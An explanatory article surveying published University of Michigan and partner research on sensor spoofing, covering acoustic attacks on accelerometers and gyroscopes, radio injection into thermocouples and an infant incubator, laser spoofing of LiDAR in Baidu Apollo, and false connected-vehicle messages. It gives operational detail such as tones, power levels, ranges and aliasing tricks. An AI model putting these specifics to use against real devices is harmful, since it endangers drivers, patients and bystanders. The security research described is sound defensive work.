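# University of Michigan research on sensor spoofing and attacks on autonomous-vehicle perception

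## What is sensor spoofing, and who at Michigan has studied it?

Sensor spoofing means feeding a sensor a false physical signal so that it gives a wrong reading. The signal can be sound, light or radio waves, and the sensor can be in a phone, a smart speaker, a pacemaker or a car. Self-driving cars have drawn much of the attention because they act on sensor readings that nobody checks first, so an obstacle that exists only in the data can make a car brake.

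Since the mid-2010s, several groups at the University of Michigan in Ann Arbor have studied sensor spoofing, usually with partners elsewhere. They have worked on motion sensors, microphones, cameras and LiDAR, which measures distance by timing the reflections of its own laser pulses. They have also done related work on false radio messages from cars to traffic lights, where the receiving system acts on things that did not happen even though every sensor may be working correctly.

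In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey paper), Yan, Shin and colleagues (2020) reserve the word "spoofing" for sensor readings that are wrong but look legitimate. Producing such readings is more ambitious than jamming a sensor. Loud sound near a gyroscope's resonant frequency (the frequency at which a mechanical part vibrates most strongly) can make this rotation sensor's output look random, and a drone that steers by it may be unable to fly. They class that as denial of service rather than spoofing.

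### From a physical quantity to a decision

Most sensors share the same sequence of parts, which an accelerometer illustrates. This chip measures acceleration in a phone or in the system that fires a car's airbag. Inside it, a tiny mass hangs on springs. When the car slows, the mass shifts, changing an electrical property called capacitance, and a circuit turns that change into a voltage. Engineers call this first part, where a physical effect becomes an electrical one, the transducer.

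The step from voltage to acceleration rests on two textbook laws, which Trippel, Weisse and colleagues (2017), in *WALNUT*, set out: Newton's, F = ma, and Hooke's law for springs, F = −kd, where m is the mass and k the stiffness of the springs. Together they give

a = −kd / m

so a voltage that follows d can stand for a. It also means that anything else that moves the mass, sound pressure included, produces a voltage of the same kind.

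The voltage is small, so an amplifier enlarges it. If the signal is too large for the amplifier, its peaks are cut flat. A low-pass filter then weakens vibrations that are too fast to be the motion of interest. Finally, an analogue-to-digital converter samples the voltage at regular intervals and turns each sample into a number. Sampling too rarely causes aliasing, in which a fast signal appears as a slow or constant one. At 1,000 samples a second, a vibration of 990 Hz gives the same readings as one of 10 Hz, and software cannot distinguish the two from those readings alone. The filter is meant to block such signals before they reach the converter, but real filters have no sharp cutoff, so some of the unwanted signal gets through. The order of the parts varies between designs, and some sensors have no filter.

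After the converter, the signal is digital and software processes it. *Light Commands* (Sugawara, Cyr and colleagues, 2020) divides a voice assistant into voice capture, speech recognition and command execution. If the recogniser outputs "open the garage door", the system usually opens the door without further checks.

LiDAR is an active sensor. It sends out a signal and measures what comes back, whereas an accelerometer or a microphone only receives. If a pulse returns after time t, the object is at distance ct/2, where c is the speed of light. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) used the Velodyne VLP-16 in its experiments. This unit has a receiving window of about 667 nanoseconds, enough for light to travel 100 metres out and back. One full scan produces a point cloud, a set of points that each have three coordinates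 and a brightness value.

Cao and colleagues traced how Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system with many industrial partners, processes the point cloud. Apollo first uses its map to discard points that lie off the road. It sorts the remaining points within 60 metres into a grid of 512 by 512 cells and computes eight values for each cell, such as the number of points and the height of the highest one. A neural network then estimates the probability that each cell belongs to an obstacle. Further code groups the likely cells into objects, fits a box around each object and tracks the boxes across scans to estimate their speed. A prediction module extrapolates the objects' paths, and a planning module decides whether to stop, yield or change lane.

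A false reading has to get through all of this before it affects how a car moves. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 121 papers on attacks against cars, ground robots and drones in *SoK*, a later survey of the same type. They stressed that a successful attack on one component does not guarantee harm at the level of the vehicle. Sensor fusion, which combines the output of several sensors into one estimate of the surroundings, may suppress the error, or the error may last for only one scan when the tracking code needs several. What an experiment in this field shows therefore depends on the stage at which the researchers stopped measuring.

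### Where a sticker, a false signal and a hacked computer enter

Mao and Cao point out in *Autonomous vehicles can be fooled to 'see' nonexistent obstacles* that someone can change a traffic sign's meaning for a camera-based system by putting stickers on it. The camera still captures the sign accurately, and the mistake happens in the neural network that interprets the picture. Yan and colleagues leave this kind of attack out of their survey because the sensor correctly measures what is in front of it. They exclude a fake finger on a fingerprint reader and a hairdryer aimed at a thermocouple (an electrical thermometer) for the same reason. A better-designed sensor would normally not help against these attacks, so the remedy has to come from elsewhere in the system, for instance from a check that the finger is alive.

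A false signal enters through the transducer or the wiring behind it, which can pick up radio waves like an aerial. The road and the software are unchanged, but the converter outputs the wrong number. Researchers call this a transduction attack, which exploits the physics of a sensor to control or corrupt its output. In their threat model (a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do), Trippel and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot touch the accelerometer or access its digitised readings, and can only cause sound to play nearby.

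A laser pulse aimed at a LiDAR is real light, just as the hairdryer's air is really hot, but the two differ in whether the sensor's measurement is correct. The thermocouple correctly measures the temperature at its tip because the hairdryer has heated it. A LiDAR measures the distance to objects, and the laser pulse can make it report an object that isn't there.

An intruder on a car's internal data network can replace good readings with bad ones after they leave the converter, without exploiting the physics of the sensor. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2018) studied a variant of this in *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control*. A connected vehicle broadcasts its position and speed by radio to other vehicles and to roadside equipment. Their attacker compromises the radio unit in a car, possibly the attacker's own, and makes it broadcast a false position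 and speed to the computer that controls a set of traffic lights. Chen and colleagues assumed that the certificate system for such messages works perfectly, but the attack still succeeds because a valid signature proves only which device sent a message, not where the car is. They call this data spoofing. It falls outside sensor spoofing as defined above, because no false physical signal reaches a sensor.

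### Adversarial examples and the attacker's knowledge

Where the software contains a neural network, a second body of research comes in. An adversarial example is an input chosen to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, adds in its taxonomy of such attacks that the altered input is similar to the original by some measure of distance. Cao and colleagues give a standard formulation, due to Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner:

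min ‖x − x′‖ₚ  subject to  M(x′) = y′  and  x′ ∈ X

The attacker looks for the smallest change to the original input x that makes the model M give y′, the wrong answer the attacker wants. The altered input is x′, and X is the set of valid inputs. The double bars measure the size of the change, and the subscript p specifies how it is measured.

Much of the research applies this to images. Instead of searching for the smallest change, it often requires that no pixel change by more than a small amount ε. If brightness runs from 0 to 255 and ε is 8, a person will hardly notice the difference. This usual pixel threat model is mathematically convenient because pixel values vary almost continuously and an attacker can calculate in which direction to change each one. It also assumes that the attacker can write any permitted value into any pixel, which a person at the roadside cannot do.

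Sound or laser light gives an attacker coarser control. It may shift a whole image at once, or add a few dozen points to a point cloud and leave the rest unchanged. But the change need not be small, because no passenger inspects the point cloud. Most of the difficulty is in working out X, the set of inputs the attacker can actually produce. Before Cao and colleagues could optimise an attack, they had to measure in the laboratory how many false points their laser could place and where, and then express that ability as a mathematical function.

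A threat model also covers how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, by NIST's definition, the attacker knows everything about the machine-learning system, including its training data and architecture. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to submit inputs and observe the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between. NIST describes white-box attacks as a way to test systems against the worst case, and black-box attacks as the most practical. Cao and colleagues assumed white-box access to Apollo's perception software, arguing that a determined attacker could obtain it by reverse engineering. That seems reasonable for a first study, though it leaves open how hard the same attack would be for someone without that access.

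These terms describe what an attacker knows about a model, but the sensor papers also need an assumption about hardware. Trippel and colleagues assumed the attacker could buy a device of the same type as the victim's, take it apart and test how it responds to different frequencies. Sugawara and colleagues assumed much the same for smart speakers, where the attacker has to locate the microphone openings, and also assumed a clear line of sight. An attack can therefore treat the software as a black box and still require close study of the chip.

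### The Michigan groups and their partners

Kevin Fu's Security and Privacy Research Group, known as SPQR, worked on medical devices and then the physics of sensors before it turned to cars. Its early work on sensor spoofing includes *Ghost Talk* (Foo Kune and colleagues, 2013), which studied radio interference with analogue sensors. Denis Foo Kune was at Michigan, and his co-authors, who included computer scientists, came from Minnesota, Massachusetts and two medical research institutions. Fu later grouped attacks by whether they use radio, sound or light in the lecture *Wicked Bizarre Physics of Sensor Security*. The laboratory has since moved with Fu to Northeastern University in Boston.

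Z. Morley Mao's RobustNet group approached the problem from the software side. *Z. Morley Mao*, a profile by the university's Center for Connected and Automated Transportation (CCAT), lists Mao's fields as network systems, mobile and distributed systems, and security. The group's vehicle papers reflect that background and tend to trace a bad input through a complete piece of software, such as Apollo or a traffic-signal controller.

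Henry Liu is a transport engineer whose interests, according to his Mobility Transformation Lab's website, include traffic flow monitoring, modelling and control, and the testing of automated vehicles. He worked with Mao and Chen on the 2018 traffic-signal paper, when all five co-authors were at Michigan. The collaboration continued in *On the Cybersecurity of Traffic Signal Control System With Connected Vehicles* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2022).

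The groups overlapped considerably. The 2019 LiDAR paper combined SPQR's knowledge of lasers and sensors with RobustNet's knowledge of driving software, and three of its authors, Benjamin Cyr, Sara Rampazzi and Fu, also worked on *Light Commands*. Fu chaired the committee for *Protecting the Security of Sensor Systems* (2022), the doctoral thesis of SPQR's Connor Bolton, and Mao and Rampazzi were members.

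Researchers elsewhere led much of the work that people associate with Michigan. *Poltergeist* (Ji, Cheng and colleagues, 2021), a study of sound and cameras, had six authors from Wenyuan Xu's Ubiquitous System Security Lab (USSLAB) at Zhejiang University in China, and Fu was the seventh. The same partnership produced *Adversarial Computer Vision via Acoustic Manipulation of Camera Sensors* (Cheng, Ji and colleagues, 2024). Xu had worked with Fu before, while at the University of South Carolina. Takeshi Sugawara of the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo is the first author of *Light Commands*, and the other four authors were at Michigan. Qi Alfred Chen earned a doctorate at Michigan and has been at the University of California, Irvine, since 2018. His group there works on both autonomous driving and connected vehicles, according to the talk *On the Cyber-Physical Security of Connected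 and Autonomous Driving Systems*.

The table names the first author of each main paper, or all of them where several share that place.

| Year | Paper | Subject | Led by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Trippel and colleagues | Accelerometers and sound | Timothy Trippel, Michigan |
| 2018 | Chen and colleagues | Traffic signals and false vehicle messages | Qi Alfred Chen, then at Michigan |
| 2019 | Cao and colleagues | LiDAR and laser pulses | Yulong Cao, Michigan |
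| 2020 (public from November 2019) | Sugawara and colleagues | Microphones and laser light | Takeshi Sugawara, University of Electro-Communications |
| 2020 | Yan and colleagues | A common model of sensor attacks | Chen Yan, Zhejiang; Hocheol Shin, KAIST (South Korea); Connor Bolton, Michigan |
| 2021 | Ji and colleagues | Cameras and sound | Xiaoyu Ji, Zhejiang |
| 2022 | Feng and colleagues | Security of traffic-signal control | Yiheng Feng, with Chen, Mao and Liu among the authors |
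| 2024 | Cheng and colleagues | Cameras and sound | Yushi Cheng, with Xu and Fu among the authors |
| 2025 | Zhang and colleagues | Survey of attacks from sensor to vehicle | Qingzhao Zhang, Michigan; Shaocheng Luo, Duke |

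## Why can software not simply trust a sensor?

Drone software stores a gyroscope's output as a whole number and steers by it, with no information about what made the gyroscope respond. Kevin Fu and Wenyuan Xu used this example in 2018 to argue that programmers treat sensor readings as facts, although sensors also respond to signals they weren't designed to detect. An attacker who finds such a signal can change the readings the software relies on without touching the software.

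### Front doors and back doors

Fu and Xu borrowed the distinction between front-door and back-door coupling from aircraft safety. In front-door coupling, an unwanted signal enters by the route built for signals of its kind, such as a radio's antenna port. In back-door coupling, it enters through wires or other parts not designed to receive signals. The 2013 *Ghost Talk* experiments used back-door coupling to put false audio into consumer devices with radio waves from 1 to 2 metres away, because the wire between microphone and amplifier acted as an aerial. Sound that shakes the mass in an accelerometer also enters by the back door. A laser pulse aimed at a LiDAR enters by the front door, because the receiver is designed to detect laser light.

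Ordinary testing tends to miss a sensor's responses to signals it was not designed to measure. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Fundamentals and Implications of Sensor Out-of-band Vulnerabilities*, point out that manufacturers mainly test how accurately a sensor measures its intended signal. Electromagnetic compatibility tests expose devices to radio interference, but only in certain frequency ranges, and data sheets typically leave out the unintended responses.

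### What a signature proves

Thieves can steal a car with a keyless lock by relaying radio messages between the car and its key. Fu and Xu note that manufacturers can stop this with properly used cryptography. This works because the key can store a secret. The heat at the tip of a thermometer contains no secret that could be used to authenticate it. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2019) write in *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* that the process of converting a physical quantity into an electrical one "fundamentally cannot be authenticated".

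Cryptography can protect a sensor reading only after the sensor has produced it. A secure processor that accepts a false temperature will sign it and, as with the false vehicle messages, the signature proves only which device the number came from. Signed updates show only that the device runs the code its maker released. Formal verification proves that the code behaves as specified for the inputs it gets, but not that those inputs are true.

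Sensors that send out their own signal are a partial exception. Yan and colleagues describe a scheme in which the sensor stops transmitting at random moments. Anything it receives during the pause cannot be an echo of its own signal and so suggests an attack, though a capable enough attacker may still evade the scheme. A device that acts on its surroundings can run a similar check. *Ghost Talk* proposes that a heart implant stimulate the tissue and check whether the expected response follows. A microphone cannot run either check because it only receives sound.

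### An impossible temperature and a believable one

Fu and Xu illustrated their argument with a thermocouple. Radio waves aimed at it caused the attached software to display −1409 °F (about −801 °C), which is impossible because nothing can be colder than absolute zero, −273 °C. One line of code could reject that reading, but it would accept a plausible false reading, such as 4 °C from a vaccine refrigerator.

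Tu, Rampazzi and colleagues (2019), in *Trick or Heat?*, a joint study by the University of Louisiana at Lafayette and Michigan, investigated how to produce believable values. A radio wave oscillates hundreds of millions of times a second and averages to zero, so it might seem unable to imitate a steady temperature. But the transistors at an amplifier's input do not respond in exact proportion to the voltage. Their response includes a squared term, and the square of an oscillation is never negative:

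(V cos ωt)² = V²/2 + (V²/2) cos 2ωt

The second part is fast, and later stages can filter it out. The first part is constant and looks just like the voltage from a warmer or colder sensor. For one common type of transistor, the current shifts by

Δi = (V / V_T)² · I / 4

where V is the amplitude of the injected wave, I is the transistor's normal current and V_T is about 26 millivolts at room temperature. Doubling the amplitude quadruples the false offset, so the attacker can set the reading by adjusting the transmitter's power. Depending on the frequency, the offset can go up or down.

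Tu and colleagues used about 3 watts of transmitted power to lower the reading of an unshielded thermocouple by about 909 °C from 0.1 metres away and by about 56 °C from 3 metres. In a room at 20 °C, the first change gives an impossible value, while the second gives −36 °C, a normal temperature for an industrial freezer. By varying the power over time, they also traced the word "HI" in the temperature record of a shielded thermocouple 1 metre away.

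They then tested an infant incubator, which heats or cools its cabin to hold the baby's skin at a set temperature. One alarm sounds if the measured skin temperature differs from the setting by more than 1 °C, and another sounds if a separate sensor measures air above 38.5 °C. False low readings made the heater run to compensate, so the measured temperature could stay close to the setting while the cabin warmed to 38.5 °C in less than ten minutes without an alarm. False high readings cooled the cabin from 36 °C to 29 °C, and this incubator has no alarm for a cold cabin. The transmitter used 4 watts and worked from 1.9 metres away for heating and 1 metre for cooling, with no obstacles in between.

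The researchers ran these tests in a laboratory on equipment they had time to study, and some circuits resisted interference better than others. A platinum resistance thermometer on one amplifier board showed no stable change under remote radio signals, although a commercial controller with the same kind of sensor did. But a missing range check does not easily explain the incubator result, because every reading was plausible and the machine's normal response to those readings caused the harm.

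Feedback of this kind can also protect a machine. Xiao and colleagues cite flight controllers that are unaffected by most disturbances faster than about 5 Hz, including many that sound induces in a gyroscope. A slow or constant error is more dangerous because the controller responds to it. If the sensor measures a rate, such as how fast a drone is turning, the error in the drone's heading also grows over time.

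### The sensor as a chain of functions

Yan and colleagues, who included Fu and Xu, wanted to give sensor engineers a compact way to describe such weaknesses. They started from a standard tool of signal processing, the transfer function, which describes how a part turns its input into its output:

xᵢ₊₁ = fᵢ(xᵢ, nᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the legitimate signal that reaches part number i, and nᵢ is the noise there. Putting m parts in a row gives the measurement y:

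y = fₘ(… f₂(f₁(x₁, n₁), n₂) …, nₘ)

An attack replaces nᵢ with nᵢ + hᵢ(aᵢ), where aᵢ is the physical signal the attacker emits and hᵢ describes how it gets into the circuit at that point, for instance how well a particular wire works as an antenna. Every later part processes whatever arrives, so a false signal that enters at the amplifier travels on to the converter as a true one would. The attacker tries to bring y as close as possible to a chosen value ŷ, and the expected gap between the two measures how good the attack is.

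Every attack in this model begins by injecting a signal. The signal often has the wrong frequency to pass for a measurement, so the attacker has to exploit imperfections in the parts to reshape it. Aliasing, clipped peaks and imperfect filters can all help, as can intermodulation distortion. When a part's response includes a squared term, two input frequencies produce their difference at the output, along with other combinations. Radio signals at 100,000,000 Hz and 100,001,000 Hz would produce an audible tone of 1,000 Hz. The same squared term causes the false offset in the thermocouple.

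Describing attacks as chains of steps suggests new ones, because a step that works on one sensor may work on another. In *Ghost Talk*, radio waves entered a microphone circuit, passed through an imperfect filter and became audible through aliasing. A 2015 experiment used sound to shake drone gyroscopes. Replacing the radio waves in the first attack with the sound from the second gives the 2017 attack on accelerometers that Yan and colleagues credit to Trippel's team. A similar substitution gives the ultrasonic voice commands of the same year.

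Both of these "predictions" came after the event, so they show little more than that the notation is consistent. Yan and colleagues also made two real forecasts. They predicted that sound could control the output of a magnetometer, a chip that senses magnetic fields, and that accelerometers would be vulnerable to an attack through intermodulation. An earlier paper had briefly mentioned that sound affected magnetometers, but Xiao and colleagues still listed magnetometers among the unexplored targets in 2026, so the magnetometer forecast has not yet been properly tested.

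The model is more immediately useful for defence. Blocking any one step breaks the chain, so if a designer defends against every known step, an attacker would need a chain made entirely of undiscovered ones. A defence designed for one type of sensor can also protect another. For example, sampling at slightly random intervals, an idea for protecting accelerometers, should also protect a microphone from attacks that rely on aliasing.

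This reasoning assumes that each defence blocks its step, but many only weaken it. Jiang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Cyber-physical Systems Under Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks*, rate metal shielding as a weak defence because an attacker can respond by transmitting more power. If a shield cuts the incoming power by a factor of 10,000, the attacker can transmit 10,000 times as much. That rating seems harsh, since the 4-watt incubator attack would then need 40 kilowatts, and nobody could hide a transmitter that powerful under a coat, but an attacker could make up some of the loss by moving closer.

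### Rival models and later criticism

*A Framework for Evaluating Security in the Presence of Signal Injection Attacks* (Giechaskiel, Zhang and Rasmussen, 2019) presented a competing model before Yan and colleagues published theirs. It uses just two transfer functions, one for the circuit and one for the analogue-to-digital converter. It defines three levels of security according to the attacker's goal, which ranges from disturbing a reading to injecting a precise waveform, and provides an algorithm for calculating a real circuit's level. The model by Yan and colleagues covers more kinds of parts and signals, but it serves mainly as a common language.

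In a 2026 paper, Xiao and colleagues criticize the 2020 model for describing attack techniques without identifying what the underlying vulnerabilities have in common, and for overlooking how practical the attacks are. Two of them, Chen Yan and Wenyuan Xu, also worked on that model. The 2026 paper classifies vulnerabilities by their physics. The attacker's signal is either the kind the sensor is meant to measure but too strong or at the wrong frequency, like ultrasound at a microphone, or a different kind, like sound at an accelerometer. The paper arranges seven forms of energy in a seven-by-seven grid of possible conversions. A sensor is vulnerable if some path through the grid leads from the attacker's signal to an electrical one that changes the output.

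The attacks they reviewed have practical limits. The longest range they found for sound attacks on motion sensors and other non-acoustic sensors was 7.7 metres, and the attacker has to know the target's resonant frequency. Radio attacks generally work only at short range, often with bulky equipment that costs more than $10,000. These figures describe what researchers have demonstrated, usually with general-purpose laboratory equipment, so they are not a physical limit.

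Neither framework deals well with LiDAR spoofing, the best-known attack on a self-driving system. Yan and colleagues include LiDAR, but they concede that their model may need new steps for attacks that work by timing the kind of signal the sensor expects. Xiao and colleagues leave LiDAR spoofing with lasers out of their review because the laser light is within the range the sensor is built to receive.

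Jiang and colleagues, again including Fu and Xu, reviewed more than 80 papers on electromagnetic attacks and defences and extended the model in another direction. They write a digital sample as

Samp[n] = S[V(t), C(t), R(t)]

where V is the input voltage, C is the clock signal that sets when the converter samples, and R is the reference against which it measures. Interference with any of the three changes the number. A second equation describes how each sample moves the whole system from one state to the next. An attacker who wants a specific result may therefore need to know what state the system is in and when it will take its next sample. In most of the attacks they reviewed, the attacker was close to the target or had physical access to it.

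### Designing for sensors that may be wrong

Fu and Xu recommended that engineers build systems that stay safe when a component is wrong, instead of trying to make each component trustworthy. Aircraft designers already do this for accidental faults, but their usual calculations assume that sensors fail independently. If two sensors each fail once in a thousand hours, and do so independently, both will be wrong in the same hour about once in a million hours. An attacker can make both fail in the same second. Xiao and colleagues describe interference that travels along a shared power cable and reaches every sensor connected to it, so duplicating those sensors does not help.

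Extra sensors also cost money and take up space. On a drone, adding motion sensors means changing the circuit board and the flight-control software. Xiao and colleagues suggest a cheaper alternative, a single accelerometer chip containing several moving masses with different resonant frequencies, so a tone that disturbs one mass would not affect another.

Fu and Xu also recommended letting software check the sensor continuously. Some sensors already hold diagnostic information that never leaves the chip. They could pass on a confidence value or a summary of the frequencies they pick up, and software could then look for energy at a known resonant frequency. Software could also compare sensors that work on different physical principles. Tu and colleagues designed a detector for temperature sensors that supports this kind of checking by looking for radio interference in the vulnerable frequency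 range and passing the result to the software, which can then judge how far to rely on the reading.

Software can check sensor data for errors, but the checks sometimes reject genuine readings. Fu and Xu cite a case with no attacker, in which an algorithm at NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, threw out genuine data from a temperature station in northern Alaska because the climate there had changed so fast that the readings looked like errors. False alarms are a harder problem for machines that run such checks many times a second. A test that runs 100 times a second and wrongly raises the alarm once in a million runs will do so about every three hours. In a car, each false alarm might mean braking for no reason, which might be what an attacker wanted.

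Their remaining recommendation is to change the hardware so that its circuits resonate less, or resonate at a frequency that nearby loudspeakers cannot produce. Sometimes changing how the chip is mounted is enough. Better filters and shielding also help, but they can weaken the signal the sensor is supposed to measure or make the device larger and more expensive. Low-power devices need more sensitive sensors, which are easier to disturb.

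Researchers do not know how well most of these measures work. Jiang and colleagues counted more than 70 papers on electromagnetic attacks since *Ghost Talk*, many of which end with a brief list of possible defences. Few of these defences have been built and tested, and detectors for electromagnetic interference still cannot reliably distinguish an attack from ordinary electrical noise.

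## How can sound make a motion sensor report false movement?

Engineers already knew that loud noise makes gyroscopes, which measure rotation, less accurate. In *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors*, Son, Shin and colleagues (2015) at KAIST in South Korea investigated whether an attacker could exploit this. They played single tones of up to 30 kHz to 15 models of gyroscope and found that seven resonated, some of them at audible frequencies. They built two drones with vulnerable gyroscopes and mounted a small speaker 10 centimetres above each gyroscope. One drone crashed in all 20 trials. The other kept flying because the sound disturbed only its measurement of heading, which a magnetometer on the same board also provided.

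The false readings made the rotor commands swing between their lowest and highest permitted values. An attacker could bring a drone down this way but could not steer it. Two years later, in *WALNUT*, Trippel and colleagues tried to control the false readings. They worked on accelerometers, which have simpler mechanics than gyroscopes.

### A mass that moves while the chip stands still

An accelerometer measures acceleration indirectly, from how far a small mass on springs has moved. Its circuit detects this movement as a change in capacitance. Fadel Adib's MIT lecture *Inertial Sensing & Acoustic Attacks* explains that the capacitance between two plates is proportional to their area divided by the gap between them, so it changes when the mass moves one plate towards the other.

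The mass also has a resonant frequency, at which it swings by itself after a push. It depends on the stiffness k of the springs and on the mass m:

f₀ = (1/2π) √(k/m)

Sound is a rapid series of small pushes. At most frequencies, the pushes soon fall out of step with the mass and work against one another. At the resonant frequency, f₀, each push arrives when the mass is already moving that way, so the swing grows until friction removes energy as fast as the sound adds it. The sensor's circuit measures only how far the mass has shifted relative to the case, so it reports movement even though the chip hardly moves. In an accelerometer that resonates at 2,900 Hz, an acceleration of 1 g (the Earth's gravity) shifts the mass by only about 30 nanometres, and a sound that moves it the same distance produces an equally large signal.

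Trippel and colleagues modelled the signal as the true acceleration s(t) plus a false part:

ŝ(t) = s(t) + A cos(2πFt + φ)

Here F is the frequency of the sound, φ is its phase (where in its cycle it starts), and A is the strength of its effect, which peaks at resonance. To check the model, they shook an accelerometer 70 times a second while a speaker 10 centimetres above it played a 2,900 Hz tone. The output was the sum of the two signals.

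### Two flaws in the circuit

A good low-pass filter can remove the false signal before it reaches the software, because the tone is far above the range the sensor can measure. Most of the chips in the study took fewer than 1,500 samples a second, so they could measure vibrations only up to 750 Hz, and most resonated above 2,500 Hz. In many chips, however, the filter's cutoff was too close to the resonant frequency or even above it, so part of the tone got through to the converter.

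Aliasing then determines what the software receives. Suppose a chip takes 350 samples a second and resonates at around 2,900 Hz. Between one sample and the next, a 2,900 Hz tone completes eight full cycles and a fraction of a ninth. The full cycles leave no trace in the samples, so the readings look like a vibration of

2,900 − 8 × 350 = 100 Hz

If the attacker lowers the tone to 2,800 Hz, it completes exactly eight cycles between samples. Every sample therefore falls at the same point on the wave, so the readings show a constant acceleration. The slightly lower tone can still move the mass because many chips resonate over a range of frequencies. The false acceleration is A cos φ, where φ is now the phase at which the samples fall, so it equals the full amplitude when they fall on the crests and zero when they fall where the wave crosses zero.

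The amplifier can cause a false reading even when the filter is good. Designers choose it to handle the largest acceleration the chip should measure, but resonance can produce a much larger signal. Suppose the signal swings between +10 and −10 units and the amplifier cuts it off at +4 and −6. The signal averaged zero before it was clipped, but its average is now negative. The filter removes the rapid swings and lets the average through, because a constant offset looks like a steady acceleration.

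### Output biasing and output control

Each flaw supports its own class of attack. Output biasing exploits the weak filter. The attacker tunes the tone until the fluctuating readings settle to a constant, then varies the tone to produce the desired signal. Changing only the loudness makes the false acceleration all positive or all negative, while shifting the phase can produce both. This is difficult because the attacker cannot see when the chip takes its samples. The digital chips in the study had imprecise clocks, and control lasted only one or two seconds. It lasted tens of seconds with analogue chips attached to a steadier converter.

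An output control attack exploits the sensor's amplifier. A louder tone causes more clipping and therefore a larger offset, so the attacker can control the sensor's reading by adjusting the volume. The signal is constant by the time it reaches the converter, so the timing of the samples no longer matters, and the attacker can control the reading indefinitely.

Trippel and colleagues tested two chips each of 20 accelerometer models from five manufacturers. In an acoustic chamber, they swept tones from 2 to 30 kHz at about 110 decibels from a speaker 10 centimetres away. Fifteen models (75%) were vulnerable to output biasing and 13 (65%) to output control. Eleven were vulnerable to both, and three showed no effect. The two chips of each model behaved identically, so an attacker can learn about a target by studying another chip of the same model.

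These percentages count models whose readings fluctuated or shifted by at least 0.1 g, which is much easier to achieve than making the readings follow a chosen signal. To show finer control, the researchers made the readings trace the letters of "WALNUT" and published such traces for six models, four under output biasing and two under output control. The sensors tested were bare chips on a table.

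The three unaffected models were all automotive sensors from Murata. Two other Murata car sensors shifted by only 0.13 and 0.15 g. Most of the unaffected sensors were larger than the vulnerable ones, which may explain their resistance. A chip that Analog Devices sold for car alarms and hill-start assistance did give false readings of up to 1.3 g, though the researchers did not test a car.

The researchers attacked two finished products. In one experiment, they played a tone at a Fitbit One fitness tracker for about 40 minutes. The tracker counted 2,100 steps without moving and earned 21 rewards points, which the researchers did not claim. The attack required no fine control because fluctuating readings already resemble walking.

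The other target was a phone app that controls a toy car by tilting the phone. A Samsung Galaxy S5 stood upright and still while its own speaker played a prepared sound file. The sound changed the phone's accelerometer readings, which made the app drive the car forwards and backwards and stop it. One app had influenced another without permission to do so. A phone's housing can make such attacks harder. The same model of accelerometer gave false readings of up to 2 g inside this phone but only 0.4 g inside a Galaxy Note 3.

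### Sampling at awkward moments

Manufacturers can fix both flaws in new chips with a better filter and an amplifier that tolerates larger signals. They can also stiffen the springs to raise the resonant frequency, but doubling that frequency leaves the circuit only a quarter as much movement to detect. For devices already in use, Trippel and colleagues proposed two changes to the software that controls sampling.

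Randomised sampling delays each sample by a random amount, up to one period of the resonant tone. At 2,900 Hz the delay is at most 345 millionths of a second, too short for a real movement to change much. The tone goes through a full cycle in that time, so each sample falls at a random point in the cycle and the tone's contribution averages out to zero over many readings. Averaging sixteen readings reduces the leftover noise to about a quarter, but it also blurs any real movement shorter than the time taken to collect them.

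In 180-degree out-of-phase sampling, the software takes two samples half a period apart and averages them. Half a period later, the false part has the opposite sign:

cos(θ + π) = −cos θ

so it cancels, while the true acceleration has hardly changed. The cancellation is exact only at one frequency. One of the two chips on which the researchers tried the method resonated anywhere between 2,200 and 6,600 Hz on one axis. With the delay set for 4,400 Hz, the middle of that range, a 2,200 Hz tone would keep about 71% of its strength.

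Both methods weakened false square waves in the laboratory. Neither stops output control, because a constant offset from the amplifier is the same whenever the software samples it. Both also need an analogue sensor whose sampling the software can control, and many digital chips sample internally. The University of Michigan's licensing page, *Methods and Systems to Protect MEMS Sensors from Intentional Acoustic Interference*, presents varied sampling as protection for gyroscopes as well as accelerometers, but later research on drones gives reasons for caution about that claim.

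### Steering a device through its gyroscope

A gyroscope chip keeps a mass vibrating in one direction. When the chip rotates, the Coriolis force pushes the mass sideways:

F = −2m(ω × v)

where ω is the rate of rotation and v the velocity of the mass. The circuit measures the sideways movement, which sound can also cause. According to research that Giechaskiel and Rasmussen cite, the false rotation fluctuates at the difference between the frequency of the sound and that of the driven vibration.

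Tu, Lin and colleagues (2018) left this step out of *Injected and Delivered* and modelled the tone as reaching the converter directly. They wanted to control finished devices without opening them, and found the constant false reading of the WALNUT attack hard to maintain. If a tone lies near the nth multiple of the sampling rate, a drift Δ in that rate changes the alias frequency by −nΔ. With a 20,000 Hz tone and 200 samples a second, n is 100, so a drift of 0.01 Hz changes the alias by 1 Hz. The false rotation then swings from one direction to the other, and the device's calculated heading keeps returning to its starting value.

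A Side-Swing attack uses the back-and-forth swings of the false rotation by making the sound loud while the rotation points the desired way and quiet while it points the other way. If the false rotation rate peaks at A and the sound is off during the quiet half, the average rate is A/π.

A Switching attack doubles this to 2A/π. It alternates between two tones on either side of a multiple of the sampling rate, for example 19,999.5 and 20,000.5 Hz at 200 samples a second. When sampled, both tones appear as a wave of half a cycle a second, but the samples run through the wave in opposite directions. If the attacker switches tones just as the false rotation is about to change sign, the signal reverses and keeps the desired sign. This method made a stationary iPhone 7 register a turn of 372 degrees in about 25 seconds.

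The attacker cannot read the gyroscope but can often watch its effects. When a scooter's motor speeds up or a virtual-reality view turns, the attacker can tell the current direction of the false signal. Of 25 devices, 23 reacted to sound, and Tu and colleagues classed 17 as controllable. These included camera stabilisers, six phones and two self-balancing scooters, tested with their wheels off the ground. The researchers sometimes used the term "controllable" loosely, applying it even to an electric unicycle that only tilted slightly.

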